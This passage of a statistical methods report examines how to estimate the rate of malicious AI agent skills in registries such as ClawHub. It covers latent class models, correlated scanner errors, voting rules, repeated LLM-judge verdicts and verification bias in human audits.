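The corrections described so far all need items with reference labels, which take a lot of work to produce. Registries already hold data that takes less work to get, because several scanners check the same skills. In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that the pattern of agreement between two imperfect medical tests can be used to estimate both tests' error rates and the true prevalence, even if nobody knows which patients are ill. Statisticians call this a latent class model, because it infers a hidden property of each item. It works only under strong assumptions, which registry scanners probably violate.

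### The Hui–Walter model

Suppose two scanners check every skill in a registry where a share π is malicious. If they make their errors independently, the four possible results have these shares:

| Result | Share of the registry |
|---|---|
| Both flag the skill | Se₁ × Se₂ × π + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − π) |
| Only scanner 1 flags it | Se₁ × (1 − Se₂) × π + (1 − Sp₁) × Sp₂ × (1 − π) |
| Only scanner 2 flags it | (1 − Se₁) × Se₂ × π + Sp₁ × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − π) |
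| Neither flags it | (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂) × π + Sp₁ × Sp₂ × (1 − π) |

The four shares add up to 100%, so a single registry supplies only three independent shares, too few to estimate the five unknowns (π and the scanners' four accuracy figures). A second registry supplies three more and adds only one unknown, its own prevalence, which brings the totals to six independent shares and six unknowns.

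de Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, list the three assumptions behind the model:

- The prevalence differs between the populations.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in every population.
- The tests are conditionally independent. Among malicious skills, for example, one scanner's result gives no information about the other's, and the same holds among harmless skills.

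For a worked example, take one registry where 2% of skills are malicious and another where 10% are. Scanner 1 has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and scanner 2 has 60% and 98%. With 100,000 skills in each registry, researchers would see these counts:

| Result | 2% malicious | 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 1,058 | 4,890 |
| Only scanner 1 flags | 5,442 | 7,610 |
| Only scanner 2 flags | 2,102 | 2,910 |
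| Neither flags | 91,398 | 84,590 |

Scanner 1 flags 6.5% of the cleaner registry and 12.5% of the other. The 6-point gap equals the scanner's Youden's J times the difference in prevalence between the registries. Scanner 2 flags 3.16% and 7.8%, so its J times the same difference equals 4.64 points.

The other two equations come from the overlap. If the scanners' flags were unrelated, both would flag 6.5% × 3.16% = 0.21% of the cleaner registry, but they both flag 1.06%. Under conditional independence, this excess arises only because malicious skills tend to attract both flags:

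Excess overlap = J₁ × J₂ × π × (1 − π)

The excess is 0.85 points in the cleaner registry and 3.92 points in the other. Solving the four equations gives prevalences of 2% and 10%, and J values of 0.75 for scanner 1 and 0.58 for scanner 2. Scanner 1's false positive rate is then 6.5% − 0.75 × 2% = 5%, and the remaining error rates follow in the same way. A mirror-image solution, with prevalences of 98% and 90% and both scanners worse than chance, fits equally well. Researchers exclude it by assuming that the scanners are better than chance.

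de Bronsvoort and colleagues applied a Bayesian version to two antibody tests on 1,473 cattle, which they divided into 13 populations by administrative area. They estimated one test's specificity at 98.6%, with an interval of 97.1% to 99.8%, and its sensitivity at 85.4%, with a much wider interval of 65.5% to 99.1%, because few of the cattle had antibodies. They also fitted the model separately to the two study regions, to check whether the tests performed similarly in both.

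*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) proposes the same method for machine learning classifiers. If only one population is available, it splits the data in two by statistical clustering. For skills, such a split could easily break the assumption of equal error rates. For instance, clustering might separate skills with scripts from those without, and detectors probably have different false positive rates on the two groups.

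Even small violations of that assumption distort the estimates. In the example, if both scanners' false positive rates are one percentage point higher in the riskier registry, the model estimates prevalences of 2.7% and 13.6% instead of 2% and 10%. The method also needs a large difference in prevalence between the registries. If the prevalences were 2% and 3%, scanner 1's flagged shares would differ by only 0.75 points, and with 10,000 skills from each registry, sampling error alone would be 0.7 points in either direction.

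### What happens when scanners share errors

Two scanners may well flag the same legitimate security tools. If the scanners in the example made errors independently, they would both flag the same 0.1% of harmless skills. The next table shows the effect of more shared false positives when each scanner's own error rates stay the same.

| Harmless skills that both flag | Estimate (true value 2%) | Estimate (true value 10%) | Estimated specificities (true values 95% and 98%) |
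|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 95.0% and 98.0% |
| 0.5% | 2.9% | 10.8% | 95.7% and 98.5% |
| 1.0% | 4.0% | 11.8% | 96.6% and 99.2% |
| 1.5% | 5.1% | 12.8% | 97.4% and 99.9% |

The model can explain the extra overlap only by assuming more malicious skills, so it overestimates both the prevalence and the specificities. In this example the estimate follows a simple formula:

Estimate = (π + t) / (1 + t), where t = (shared false positives beyond chance) / (J₁ × J₂)

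When the scanners both flag 1% of harmless skills, t is 0.009 / 0.435, or about 0.02. The estimated share of malicious skills would then be 2% for a registry that has none, and 2.2% for a registry where the true share is 0.16%, the figure Liu and colleagues confirmed in their sandbox study.

Shared successes lower the estimates. If both scanners catch the same 54% of malicious skills, instead of the 48% expected from independent scanners, the estimates fall to 1.8% and 8.8%. This error is proportional to the prevalence, whereas shared false positives add a nearly fixed amount, so shared false positives are the bigger problem when the behaviour is rare.

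The researchers could not detect the problem from the data, because with six unknowns and six frequencies the model reproduces every count exactly in each row of the table. Scanning more registries would not help, because the wrong solution fits every additional registry perfectly too, with each prevalence shifted by the same formula. Comparing the number of frequencies with the number of unknowns is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model can recover the true rate.

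### Models that allow dependence

Researchers can add shared errors to the model explicitly. de Bronsvoort and colleagues use two covariance terms, one for cases (covDp) and one for non-cases (covDn). The share that both tests flag becomes:

(Se₁ × Se₂ + covDp) × π + [(1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) + covDn] × (1 − π)

Each covariance has an upper limit, because two tests can't jointly flag more items than either flags alone. In the scanner example, covDn can be at most 1.9 points, which it reaches if scanner 1 flags every harmless skill that scanner 2 flags. But the two new terms bring the total to eight unknowns, and the counts in the two-scanner example can't determine them all. A Bayesian analysis still produces an answer, but that answer depends partly on prior assumptions about the error rates.

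A third detector helps more. Three detectors give eight possible patterns of results, and therefore seven free frequencies, even in a single population. The unknowns are also seven: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Otero-Abad, Armua-Fernandez and colleagues (2017), in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, give the general condition for R conditionally independent tests:

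Populations needed ≥ R / (2^(R−1) − 1)

With four detectors, there are six more frequencies than unknowns if the detectors' errors are independent, but those errors can depend on each other in more than six ways. Otero-Abad and colleagues ran four tests for a tapeworm on 300 foxes and began with nine covariance terms. Even with one specificity fixed at 100%, their model had 17 unknowns and only 15 frequencies. They then dropped the covariances that appeared to be zero and estimated that 59.5% of the foxes had the tapeworm, with an interval of 43.1% to 66.4%.

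Other models describe dependence with fewer parameters. A latent trait model gives each item a hidden characteristic, such as how severe a case is, that affects several tests. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares this model with a more flexible one that estimates a separate correlation for each pair of tests. Both need at least three tests to model dependence properly.

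Prevalence estimates can depend more on the choice of model than on the data. Lewis and Torgerson analyse an example with three tests on 200 subjects, in which the average test is positive 44% of the time. The estimated prevalence is 18.3% assuming all the tests are independent, but 36.2% if two of them can be correlated among true cases. They recommend comparing many models and choosing the one that the data support best. They also cite a rare comparison with a known reference standard, in which a latent class model put the prevalence at 42% when the true figure was 54%.

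The usual checks often point to the wrong model. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, in which only tests 1 and 2 were correlated, and only among cases. They fitted a model that assumed independence. The most sensitive check compares the observed correlation between each pair of tests with the one the model predicts. It detected some problem in 74% of the fitted models, but flagged the correlated pair in only 12% and tests 3 and 4, which were uncorrelated, in 65%.

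One of their examples shows why. All four tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and half the subjects are cases. Tests 1 and 2 share errors, so they agree on 87% of subjects, while every other pair agrees on 82%. The model fits the high agreement by overestimating the accuracy of tests 1 and 2 and underestimating that of tests 3 and 4. It then predicts that tests 3 and 4 agree on only 79% of subjects, less than the observed 82%, so this pair appears to have the unexplained correlation. A researcher who followed the check would add a covariance term for the wrong pair.

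Across all the simulations, the 95% intervals for the sensitivities of the correlated tests contained the true values only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 subjects, this fell to about 5%, because more data narrowed the intervals without removing the bias. The simulations used prevalences of 20% and 50%. The checks were weaker at 20%, so they may be even less useful for rare misbehaviour.

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports that a latent class model that wrongly assumes independence still gives much better estimates than treating one imperfect test as the truth. This is a good reason to use the simple model instead of a single test, but it doesn't show that its estimates are accurate enough to measure a rate near 1%.

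### How often registry scanners agree

The ClawHub snapshot that Koc and colleagues released in 2026 is detailed enough to try the three-detector model on. They recorded whether VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector flagged each of 67,453 skills.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.2% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.3% |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.7% |
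| Static analysis only | 805 | 1.2% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,043 | 4.5% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 2,818 | 4.2% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 118 | 0.2% |
| All three | 468 | 0.7% |

Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. No pair of scanners had a κ above 0.082.

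Some of this disagreement arises because the detectors flagged different shares of skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% and static analysis 6.6%, so κ for that pair could not exceed 0.14 even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. The disagreement between VirusTotal and static analysis is more informative because they flagged similar shares (7.7% and 6.6%). Their κ could have reached 0.91 but was 0.054. They flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 343 expected by chance.

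Scanners on Skills.sh overlapped just as little. *Context Matters* compares five detectors on 27,111 skills: the registry's three scanners, the Cisco scanner and the researchers' GPT-5.3 judge. In total, 8,402 skills received at least one flag, but 6,032 of those received only one and 33 received all five. The GPT-5.3 judge flagged a third of the skills that Cisco flagged, while Cisco flagged only 10.2% of the skills that the judge flagged. These shares differ only because the judge flagged about three times as many skills as Cisco.

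#### The three-scanner model on ClawHub

If the three ClawHub scanners make independent errors, their counts imply that 38% of skills are cases. The model doesn't define a case, but we can compare its estimates with ClawScan's verdicts.

| | Flags among the model's cases | Flags among "suspicious" skills | Flags among the model's non-cases | Flags among "clean" skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 13% | 12.7% | 4% | 4.4% |
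| Static analysis | 17% | 12.0% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| SkillSpector | 80% | 75.3% | 29% | 32.7% |

The model's cases closely resemble the skills that ClawScan labelled suspicious, which made up 37.8% of the snapshot. At best, the 38% is the share of skills that need review, not the share that are malicious. The resemblance isn't independent confirmation, because ClawScan uses the three scanners' results in reaching its verdict.

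The 38% figure depends heavily on the independence assumption, even as an estimate of how many skills need review. Static analysis and SkillSpector both examine a skill's text, so they may share false positives. If the model allows shared false positives, every row of the following table reproduces all eight counts exactly.

| Cases | Non-cases that both would flag by chance | Non-cases that both flag | VirusTotal's sensitivity |
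|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 13% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 39% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 74% |

A correlation of only about 0.16 between the two scanners' false positives would lower the estimated prevalence from 38% to 5%. The lowest possible prevalence in this version of the model is 3.6%, at which VirusTotal would catch every case. Dependence between other pairs of scanners would widen the range further. The ClawHub counts are based on tens of thousands of skills, so sampling error contributes almost nothing to this uncertainty.

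#### Different scanners may detect different things

Lewis and Torgerson stress that researchers must define the disease before they fit a latent class model, or the results can't be meaningfully interpreted. The model assumes that every detector tests for the same condition, which Koc and colleagues' results make doubtful.

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector |
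|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. As a detector of malicious skills, it did worse than chance, because it flagged 48.8% of all the other skills. Koc and colleagues attribute this to VirusTotal targeting malware while SkillSpector targets authority and disclosure. For example, SkillSpector gave its maximum risk score to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, but ClawScan judged the skill clean because the copying was disclosed.

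The 6.8% may be too low because Koc and colleagues counted missing and failed scans as unflagged. SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, and some of the malicious skills could be among them. The verdicts are also a language model's judgments rather than established facts.

Flags on the same skill can also refer to different problems. In *Skill or Threat?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mapped the scanners' risk categories to a common list of mechanisms, such as code execution or the manipulation of software dependencies. They compared four scanners on 386 skills listed on both ClawHub and Skills.sh. SkillSpector and Snyk both reported a mechanism for 59 of these skills, but for 37 of the 59 they had no mechanism in common. Across all four scanners, 79.9% of the distinct skill-mechanism pairs appeared in only one scanner's reports. The figure was 82.4% for three scanners on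 317 *MalSkillBench* skills labelled malicious.

Some of these differences are only in the wording. In one malicious skill, the Cisco and Caterpillar scanners flagged the same command, which downloads and runs a remote installer, but Cisco's category corresponds to dependency manipulation and Caterpillar's to code execution. Low agreement on mechanisms therefore doesn't prove that the scanners detected different behaviour. Gao and colleagues also caution against treating several "low risk" results as independent evidence of safety, because scanners that look for similar mechanisms may miss the same threats.

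### "Any scanner", "majority" and "all scanners"

A simpler approach is to combine the flags with a voting rule, but the choice of rule can change the published rate by a factor of more than 70 on ClawHub and more than 250 on Skills.sh.

| Skill counts as bad if flagged by | ClawHub, three scanners | Skills.sh, five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 52.8% | 31.0% |
| A majority | 9.6% | 2.7% |
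| All | 0.69% | 0.12% |

In June 2026, about three weeks after the ClawHub snapshot, Xiong and Zhang compared static analysis, VirusTotal and an LLM-based scanner on 61,990 ClawHub skills. Of these skills, 39.0% were flagged by at least one scanner and 0.72% by all three.

A voting rule is itself a detector, with its own sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a third scanner with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity is added to the two in the earlier example, and all three make independent errors. Flagging a skill when any scanner flags it gives a sensitivity of 97.6% but a false positive rate of 16.2%. Requiring all three to flag it lowers the false positive rate to 0.01% but catches only 33.6% of malicious skills. A majority vote has a sensitivity of 78.8% and a false positive rate of 0.78%.

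| True prevalence | Any scanner | Majority | All scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 16.4% | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| 2% | 17.8% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 24.3% | 8.6% | 3.4% |

The majority vote's estimate is close to the true rate at a prevalence of 2% only because its false positives and missed cases nearly cancel out. At 0.2% the vote overstates the rate more than fourfold, and at 10% it understates the rate. Researchers could correct any of these estimates with the Rogan–Gladen formula, but they would first need to measure the sensitivity and specificity of the voting rule itself.

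Unanimous flags are less reliable if the scanners share false positives. If all three flag the same 1% of harmless skills, such as security tools, counting only the skills that every scanner flags would give an estimate of about 1.1% in a registry where only 0.2% of skills are malicious.

On ClawHub, stricter voting mostly selects for something other than malice, at least by ClawScan's verdicts:

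| Rule | Skills flagged | Of the 206 malicious skills, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any scanner | 35,600 | 156 |
| Majority | 6,447 | Between 20 and 34 |
| All scanners | 468 | At most 14 |

At least 454 of the 468 skills that all three scanners flagged did not have a malicious verdict. Fifty of the malicious skills had no flag from any scanner, and ClawScan identified them from other evidence, such as their origin and moderation history. Xiong and Zhang's human reviewers likewise thought that about a quarter of the unflagged skills in their pool deserved a flag.

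Agreement between two detectors was not strong evidence that a skill was malicious on Skills.sh and the other GitHub-based sources either. Holzbauer and colleagues checked the repositories of a sample of skills that both the Cisco scanner and the GPT-5.3 judge had flagged, and only 0.52% of the skills still looked suspicious. The check used a language model that had access to only a few files per project, so it may have missed some malicious skills.

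Voting also throws away information. *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable* makes this point about tuberculosis tests. Under an "any positive" rule, a patient with one positive and three negative results counts the same as a patient with four positives. A latent class model uses the full pattern of results, but it relies on assumptions that make its estimates fragile.

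### Asking the same model several times

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so researchers often ask an LLM judge for several verdicts on each item and take the majority. This is cheaper than running several scanners, but it doesn't correct errors that the model makes consistently.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much the repeated verdicts add. Seven open-weight models judged whether answers to 250 reasoning questions matched a reference answer, under three prompts, one of which withheld the reference. Each model gave ten verdicts per question and prompt, for a total of 52,500. Human labels showed which answers were correct.

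The key quantity is the intraclass correlation ρ, which measures how closely verdicts on the same item resemble each other among items with the same true status. It determines how many independent verdicts N repeated ones are worth:

Effective number of verdicts = N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Collecting more verdicts hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent verdicts cannot exceed 1/ρ. For the model with the lowest ρ under the standard prompt, this number rises from 1.81 with ten verdicts to 1.89 with twenty, and its limit is 1.99.

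A standard latent class model for repeated verdicts uses a binomial distribution, which treats the verdicts as independent. This fails when a judge repeats its mistakes. Suppose a judge checks each of 100 harmless outputs ten times, and always flags the same 15 and never the other 85. Fitting the model to these verdicts would lead us to conclude that the judge is almost perfect and that 15 outputs are harmful.

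Zhang and Martinez replace the binomial with a beta-binomial distribution. Each item has its own probability of a positive verdict, drawn from one distribution for cases and another for non-cases, and ρ controls how much these probabilities vary. The judge could then flag a particular harmless security tool nearly every time, even if it seldom flags harmless items in general. Estimating the prevalence, both error rates and ρ requires at least five verdicts per item, and can still fail for some exceptional combinations of values. When ρ is 1, every repeat gives the same answer, so adding repeats cannot separate errors from true cases.

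Combining the two halves of the benchmark with seven models and three prompts gave 42 settings. The table shows how often each model's 95% intervals contained the value calculated from human labels.

| | Balanced half: prevalence | Balanced half: false positive rate | Harder half: prevalence | Harder half: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 62% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| Beta-binomial | 90% | 90% | 90% | 57% |

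The binomial model underestimated the judge's total error rate in every setting, by a median of 31 percentage points. Most of the beta-binomial model's failures on the harder half came from seven settings where the judge did no better than chance, which violates one of the model's assumptions.

The better coverage comes with much wider intervals. On the balanced half, the beta-binomial intervals for the false positive rate were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 for the binomial. An interval that wide reflects the uncertainty better, but it is nearly useless for correcting a rate of 1%. The study also didn't test the method on rare events, because correct answers, which counted as cases, made up 49% and 24% of the two samples.

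Zhang and Martinez ran simulations with a true prevalence of 30%, a false positive rate of 15% and a sensitivity of 90%. They found that the benefit of repeated verdicts disappeared as the correlation rose. The table shows the average error in the estimated prevalence, in percentage points, with ten verdicts per item.

| Method | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | +7.2 | +7.6 | +7.5 | +8.2 |
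| Majority vote | −0.1 | +6.6 | +7.2 | +8.2 |
| Binomial model | −0.6 | +7.3 | +7.6 | +8.4 |
| Beta-binomial model | −0.6 | −1.6 | +5.3 | +8.2 |

When verdicts are independent, a majority vote removes nearly all the error. At a correlation of 0.9, neither a majority vote nor the beta-binomial model is better than a single verdict, and the model's 95% interval contains the true prevalence only 44% of the time.

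A few human labels helped far more than extra verdicts. In the 35 settings where the judge was better than chance, labelling 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated prevalence from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Zhang and Martinez chose labelled items with the same share of correct answers as the whole sample, whereas in a simple random sample that share would vary by chance.

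## Checking samples by hand

Human reviewers can find out what share of a scanner's flags are correct. If they also check unflagged skills, they can estimate how many malicious ones the scanner missed. Many registry studies check only the flagged skills, because reviewers have little time and malicious skills should be more common in that group. *MOTIF* (2021), a reference collection of malware, notes that fully analysing an unfamiliar sample can take a human analyst ten hours on average.

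In the running example, the scanner flagged 585 of 10,000 skills. Suppose reviewers pick 100 of those 585 at random and find that 15 are malicious. The scanner's precision is then about 15%, with a 95% interval of 9% to 24%. This implies about 88 malicious skills among the 585, with an interval of 51 to 138. This estimates the minimum number in the registry, because the scanner may have missed other malicious skills.

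The estimate depends on how the reviewers chose the 100 skills. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that a test's predictive values stay unbiased if the decision to check a patient depends only on the test result, but not if it also depends on other information. Suppose the reviewers check the 100 flagged skills that look most dangerous, and half are malicious. Applying that 50% to all 585 flagged skills would give an estimate of 293 malicious skills, when the true number is 90. Snyk's reviewers confirmed 76 malicious skills after examining only some of the flagged ones, so nobody can scale up that figure without knowing how they chose which skills to examine.

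Checking flagged skills also provides no information about the unflagged ones. In their sandbox study, Liu and colleagues found suspicious patterns in 4,287 of 98,380 skills and examined only those further. If 0.1% of the other 94,093 were malicious, the study missed about 94 malicious skills, compared with the 157 it confirmed.

### Verification bias

Checking mostly flagged items also distorts the scanner's measured accuracy. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented cancer screening programme for 500 patients, in which doctors biopsy most patients with an abnormal scan but few with a normal one.

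| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Cancers expected if everyone had a biopsy | 67 | 50 |

Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal for 35 of the 60 patients without cancer, a specificity of 58%. The last row of the table corrects for the missing biopsies by applying the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each column to every patient in it. The corrected sensitivity is 57% (67 of 117) and the corrected specificity is 91% (350 of 383). The scan is therefore specific but not sensitive, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggest. The uncorrected cancer rate is also too high, at 48% instead of 23%.

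If a registry study checks only flagged skills, all the malicious skills and all the harmless skills in its sample have flags. The scanner therefore appears to have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, whatever its true error rates.

Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that doctors chose patients for biopsy at random within each column. If they favoured those with worrying symptoms among the patients with normal scans, the cancer rate of 5 in 40 is too high for the other 360. De Groot and colleagues describe more flexible corrections that use everything recorded about each patient, but they point out that researchers can't test from their own data whether something unrecorded also influenced the choice.

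A related bias arises when researchers check flagged and unflagged items in different ways. de Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were supposed to have an X-ray, and those who tested negative were supposed to get a phone call 7 to 10 days later. 181 patients who tested negative had an X-ray anyway, and their X-rays showed that a negative test was less reliable at ruling out a fracture than the study had reported. Registry researchers would introduce the same bias if they ran flagged skills in a sandbox but only skimmed the text of unflagged ones.

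### When reviewers find no missed cases

Suppose the reviewers also check 200 of the 9,415 unflagged skills, chosen at random, and none is malicious. The best estimate is then 88 malicious skills, all of them flagged, or about 0.9% of the registry. This is close to the true rate of 1% but much less certain than it looks.

If a share q of the unflagged skills is malicious, the probability of finding none in n checks is (1 − q)^n. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so if n checks find no malicious skills, the upper 95% limit on q is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30.

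For 200 checks, the limit is 1.5%, or about 140 missed cases among the 9,415 unflagged skills. That is more than the 88 malicious skills estimated among the flagged ones. Even if the estimate for the flagged skills is exactly right, the malicious share of the registry could therefore be as high as 2.3%, and the scanner's sensitivity could be anywhere from 38% to 100%.

Finding a single missed case would change the results dramatically.

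| Malicious skills among the 200 | Chance of this result | Estimated missed cases | Estimated prevalence | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 0 | 0.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 17% | 47 | 1.3% | 65% |
| 2 | 2% | 94 | 1.8% | 48% |

The scanner actually missed ten skills, and its sensitivity is 90%. No result in the table is close to both figures, because each malicious skill in the sample represents 47 in the registry.

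Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published medical research. In a study of a cervical cancer test, 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination, and the reported sensitivity was 100% after correction for verification bias. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. In their simulations of 5,000 patients, a tenth of whom had a definitive diagnosis, the estimate of the test's overall accuracy was as uncertain as one from a study of about 100 patients who all had a definitive diagnosis.

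The 140 is an upper limit, not a cautious estimate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that upper limits can mislead people who use them in further calculations. For instance, a registry that compared two scanners by their upper limits would tend to prefer whichever one had been checked more. They recommend a Bayesian analysis with a prior based on what researchers already know, because priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers. In this example, two common priors of that kind put the average number of missed skills at 47 and 23.

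More checks would lower the limit, but slowly. The reviewers would have to check about 565 unflagged skills without finding a malicious one to bring it down to 50 missed skills, and about 2,800 to bring it down to ten.

### Sampling by group and inclusion weights

Running an imperfect test on everyone and a definitive one on a subset is called two-phase sampling, as Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation*. As in a weighted benchmark, researchers can sample some groups more heavily if they give each checked item an inclusion weight, the number of items it represents. *Psychiatric morbidity among resident doctors in a tertiary hospital in Nigeria* gives the usual formula for such surveys:

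Estimated prevalence = (sum of the weights of the true cases) / (sum of all the weights)

In the example, each checked skill has a weight of 585/100 = 5.85 if the scanner flagged it and 9,415/200 = 47 if it didn't. The 15 malicious skills have a total weight of 88, so an estimated 0.9% of the 10,000 skills are malicious. Without weights, the estimate would be 15 out of 300, or 5%.

Sampling flagged and unflagged skills separately makes the estimate more precise. Checking 300 skills chosen at random from the whole registry would give a 95% margin of about ±1.1 percentage points, while checking 100 flagged and 200 unflagged skills gives about ±0.6 points. But the standard formula for this margin uses the variation within each group's sample, and a sample with no cases has no variation. If reviewers find no cases among the 200 unflagged skills, the formula gives ±0.4 points, as if they had proved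 that the scanner missed nothing.

Koc and colleagues suggest that people label part of their ClawHub snapshot, with extra checks where the scanners disagree. That would be a good way to study difficult cases, but researchers would need sampling weights to estimate a rate from the labels, because cases where the scanners disagree would be overrepresented.

#### Dementia surveys in Brazil

Chaimowicz and Burdorf (2015), in *Reliability of Nationwide Prevalence Estimates of Dementia*, show how much unflagged cases can affect a prevalence estimate. In several Brazilian surveys, interviewers gave older people a short screening test, and specialists then examined mainly those who screened positive. The three surveys that Chaimowicz and Burdorf consider most reliable estimated the prevalence among people aged 65 and over at 7.1% to 8.3%. Adjusting for the accuracy of the screening gave best estimates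 of 15.2% to 16.3%.

The adjustment adds the cases expected among people who screened negative, using the same formula as the efficient estimator for LLM judges. In a survey in Ribeirão Preto, 18.9% of participants aged 60 and over screened positive. Specialists diagnosed dementia in 52% of the positives they examined and in 3.3% of a random sample of the negatives. The formula gives a prevalence of 9.8% + 2.7% = 12.5%, so more than a fifth of the people with dementia had screened negative.

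The review lists a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 32% for this screening test. That specificity cannot apply to the whole survey, because the test would have flagged 68% of the healthy participants, but it flagged only 18.9% of all participants. The listed figures probably come from unweighted results for only the people whom specialists examined. Weighting the same results gives a sensitivity of about 79% and a specificity of about 90%.

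In another survey, in Catanduva, the specialists examined nobody who screened negative. Chaimowicz and Burdorf therefore assumed that 10% of the negatives had dementia, a figure they acknowledge is arbitrary. By their formula, that assumption contributes 8.6 points of the 16.2% adjusted prevalence, or more than half.

### The ClawHub audit

Xiong and Zhang checked both flagged and unflagged skills in their audit of ClawHub's scanners. In June 2026, all three scanners had a usable result for 61,990 listings. The audit drew on only the 276 of these whose files all matched an archive from 20 March, so that the reviewers judged exactly the files in the listed version. No newer archive was available because the public repository of ClawHub's published skill files had since gone offline.

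At least one scanner had flagged 122 of the 276 skills, and none had flagged the other 154. Xiong and Zhang divided the flagged skills into seven groups, one for each combination of scanners that had flagged them, and the unflagged skills into three groups by how much access they seemed to need. They sampled 80 flagged and 100 unflagged skills, with at least one from every group, and weighted the results to represent all 276 skills.

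Two reviewers, with seven and five years of experience in software security, labelled all 180 skills separately and without seeing the scanners' results. For each skill, they recorded whether it deserved a flag, what action should be taken, how risky it was and how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed that 69 skills deserved a flag and 111 did not. The table compares the scanners' results with these final labels and gives 95% intervals in brackets.

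| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based scanner | 61.06% (52.86–70.17) | 81.28% (76.07–86.71) | 67.40% (56.14–78.15) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (16.53–27.27) | 95.38% (91.97–98.55) | 74.84% (57.25–91.94) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19.44–31.08) | 84.54% (80.95–87.72) | 50.74% (38.92–62.55) |

These intervals may be too narrow. Xiong and Zhang calculated them by repeatedly resampling the skills within each group. If a rare combination of scanners contributed only one skill, resampling would return that same skill every time and show no uncertainty for its group.

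After weighting, the reviewers thought that 24.16% of the unflagged skills, or about 37 of the 154, deserved a flag. The audit's figures imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved one, so the scanners together missed roughly a third of them. Flagging a skill when any scanner flags it would have a sensitivity of about 65%, only four points above the LLM-based scanner alone, and would raise the false positive rate from 19% to about 31%.

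The reviewers also flagged other concerns, such as privacy or money, so none of these figures measures malice. The scanners' flags were similarly broad. The LLM-based scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. VirusTotal, which looks for malware, may have missed many of the cases the reviewers flagged because those cases involved none.

#### Why the audit cannot correct the registry's rate

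VirusTotal flagged about 7.7% of the registry in both Xiong and Zhang's June data and Koc and colleagues' snapshot from May. In the audit, its false positive rate was 15.46%. Putting the audit's error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an impossible result:

(0.077 − 0.1546) / (0.2511 − 0.1546) ≈ −80%

Sampling error in the audit doesn't explain the negative estimate. The estimate remains negative even at the upper end of the interval for specificity, where the false positive rate is 12.3%.

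The other two scanners give different estimates for the same registry. The LLM-based scanner flagged about 36% of listings in June, or about 41% after correcting for its errors. Static analysis flagged 6.6% in May, or about 11% after correction if its error rates were the same as in the audit. All three corrected figures should estimate the share of skills that deserve a flag, so the audit's error rates can't all apply to the whole registry.

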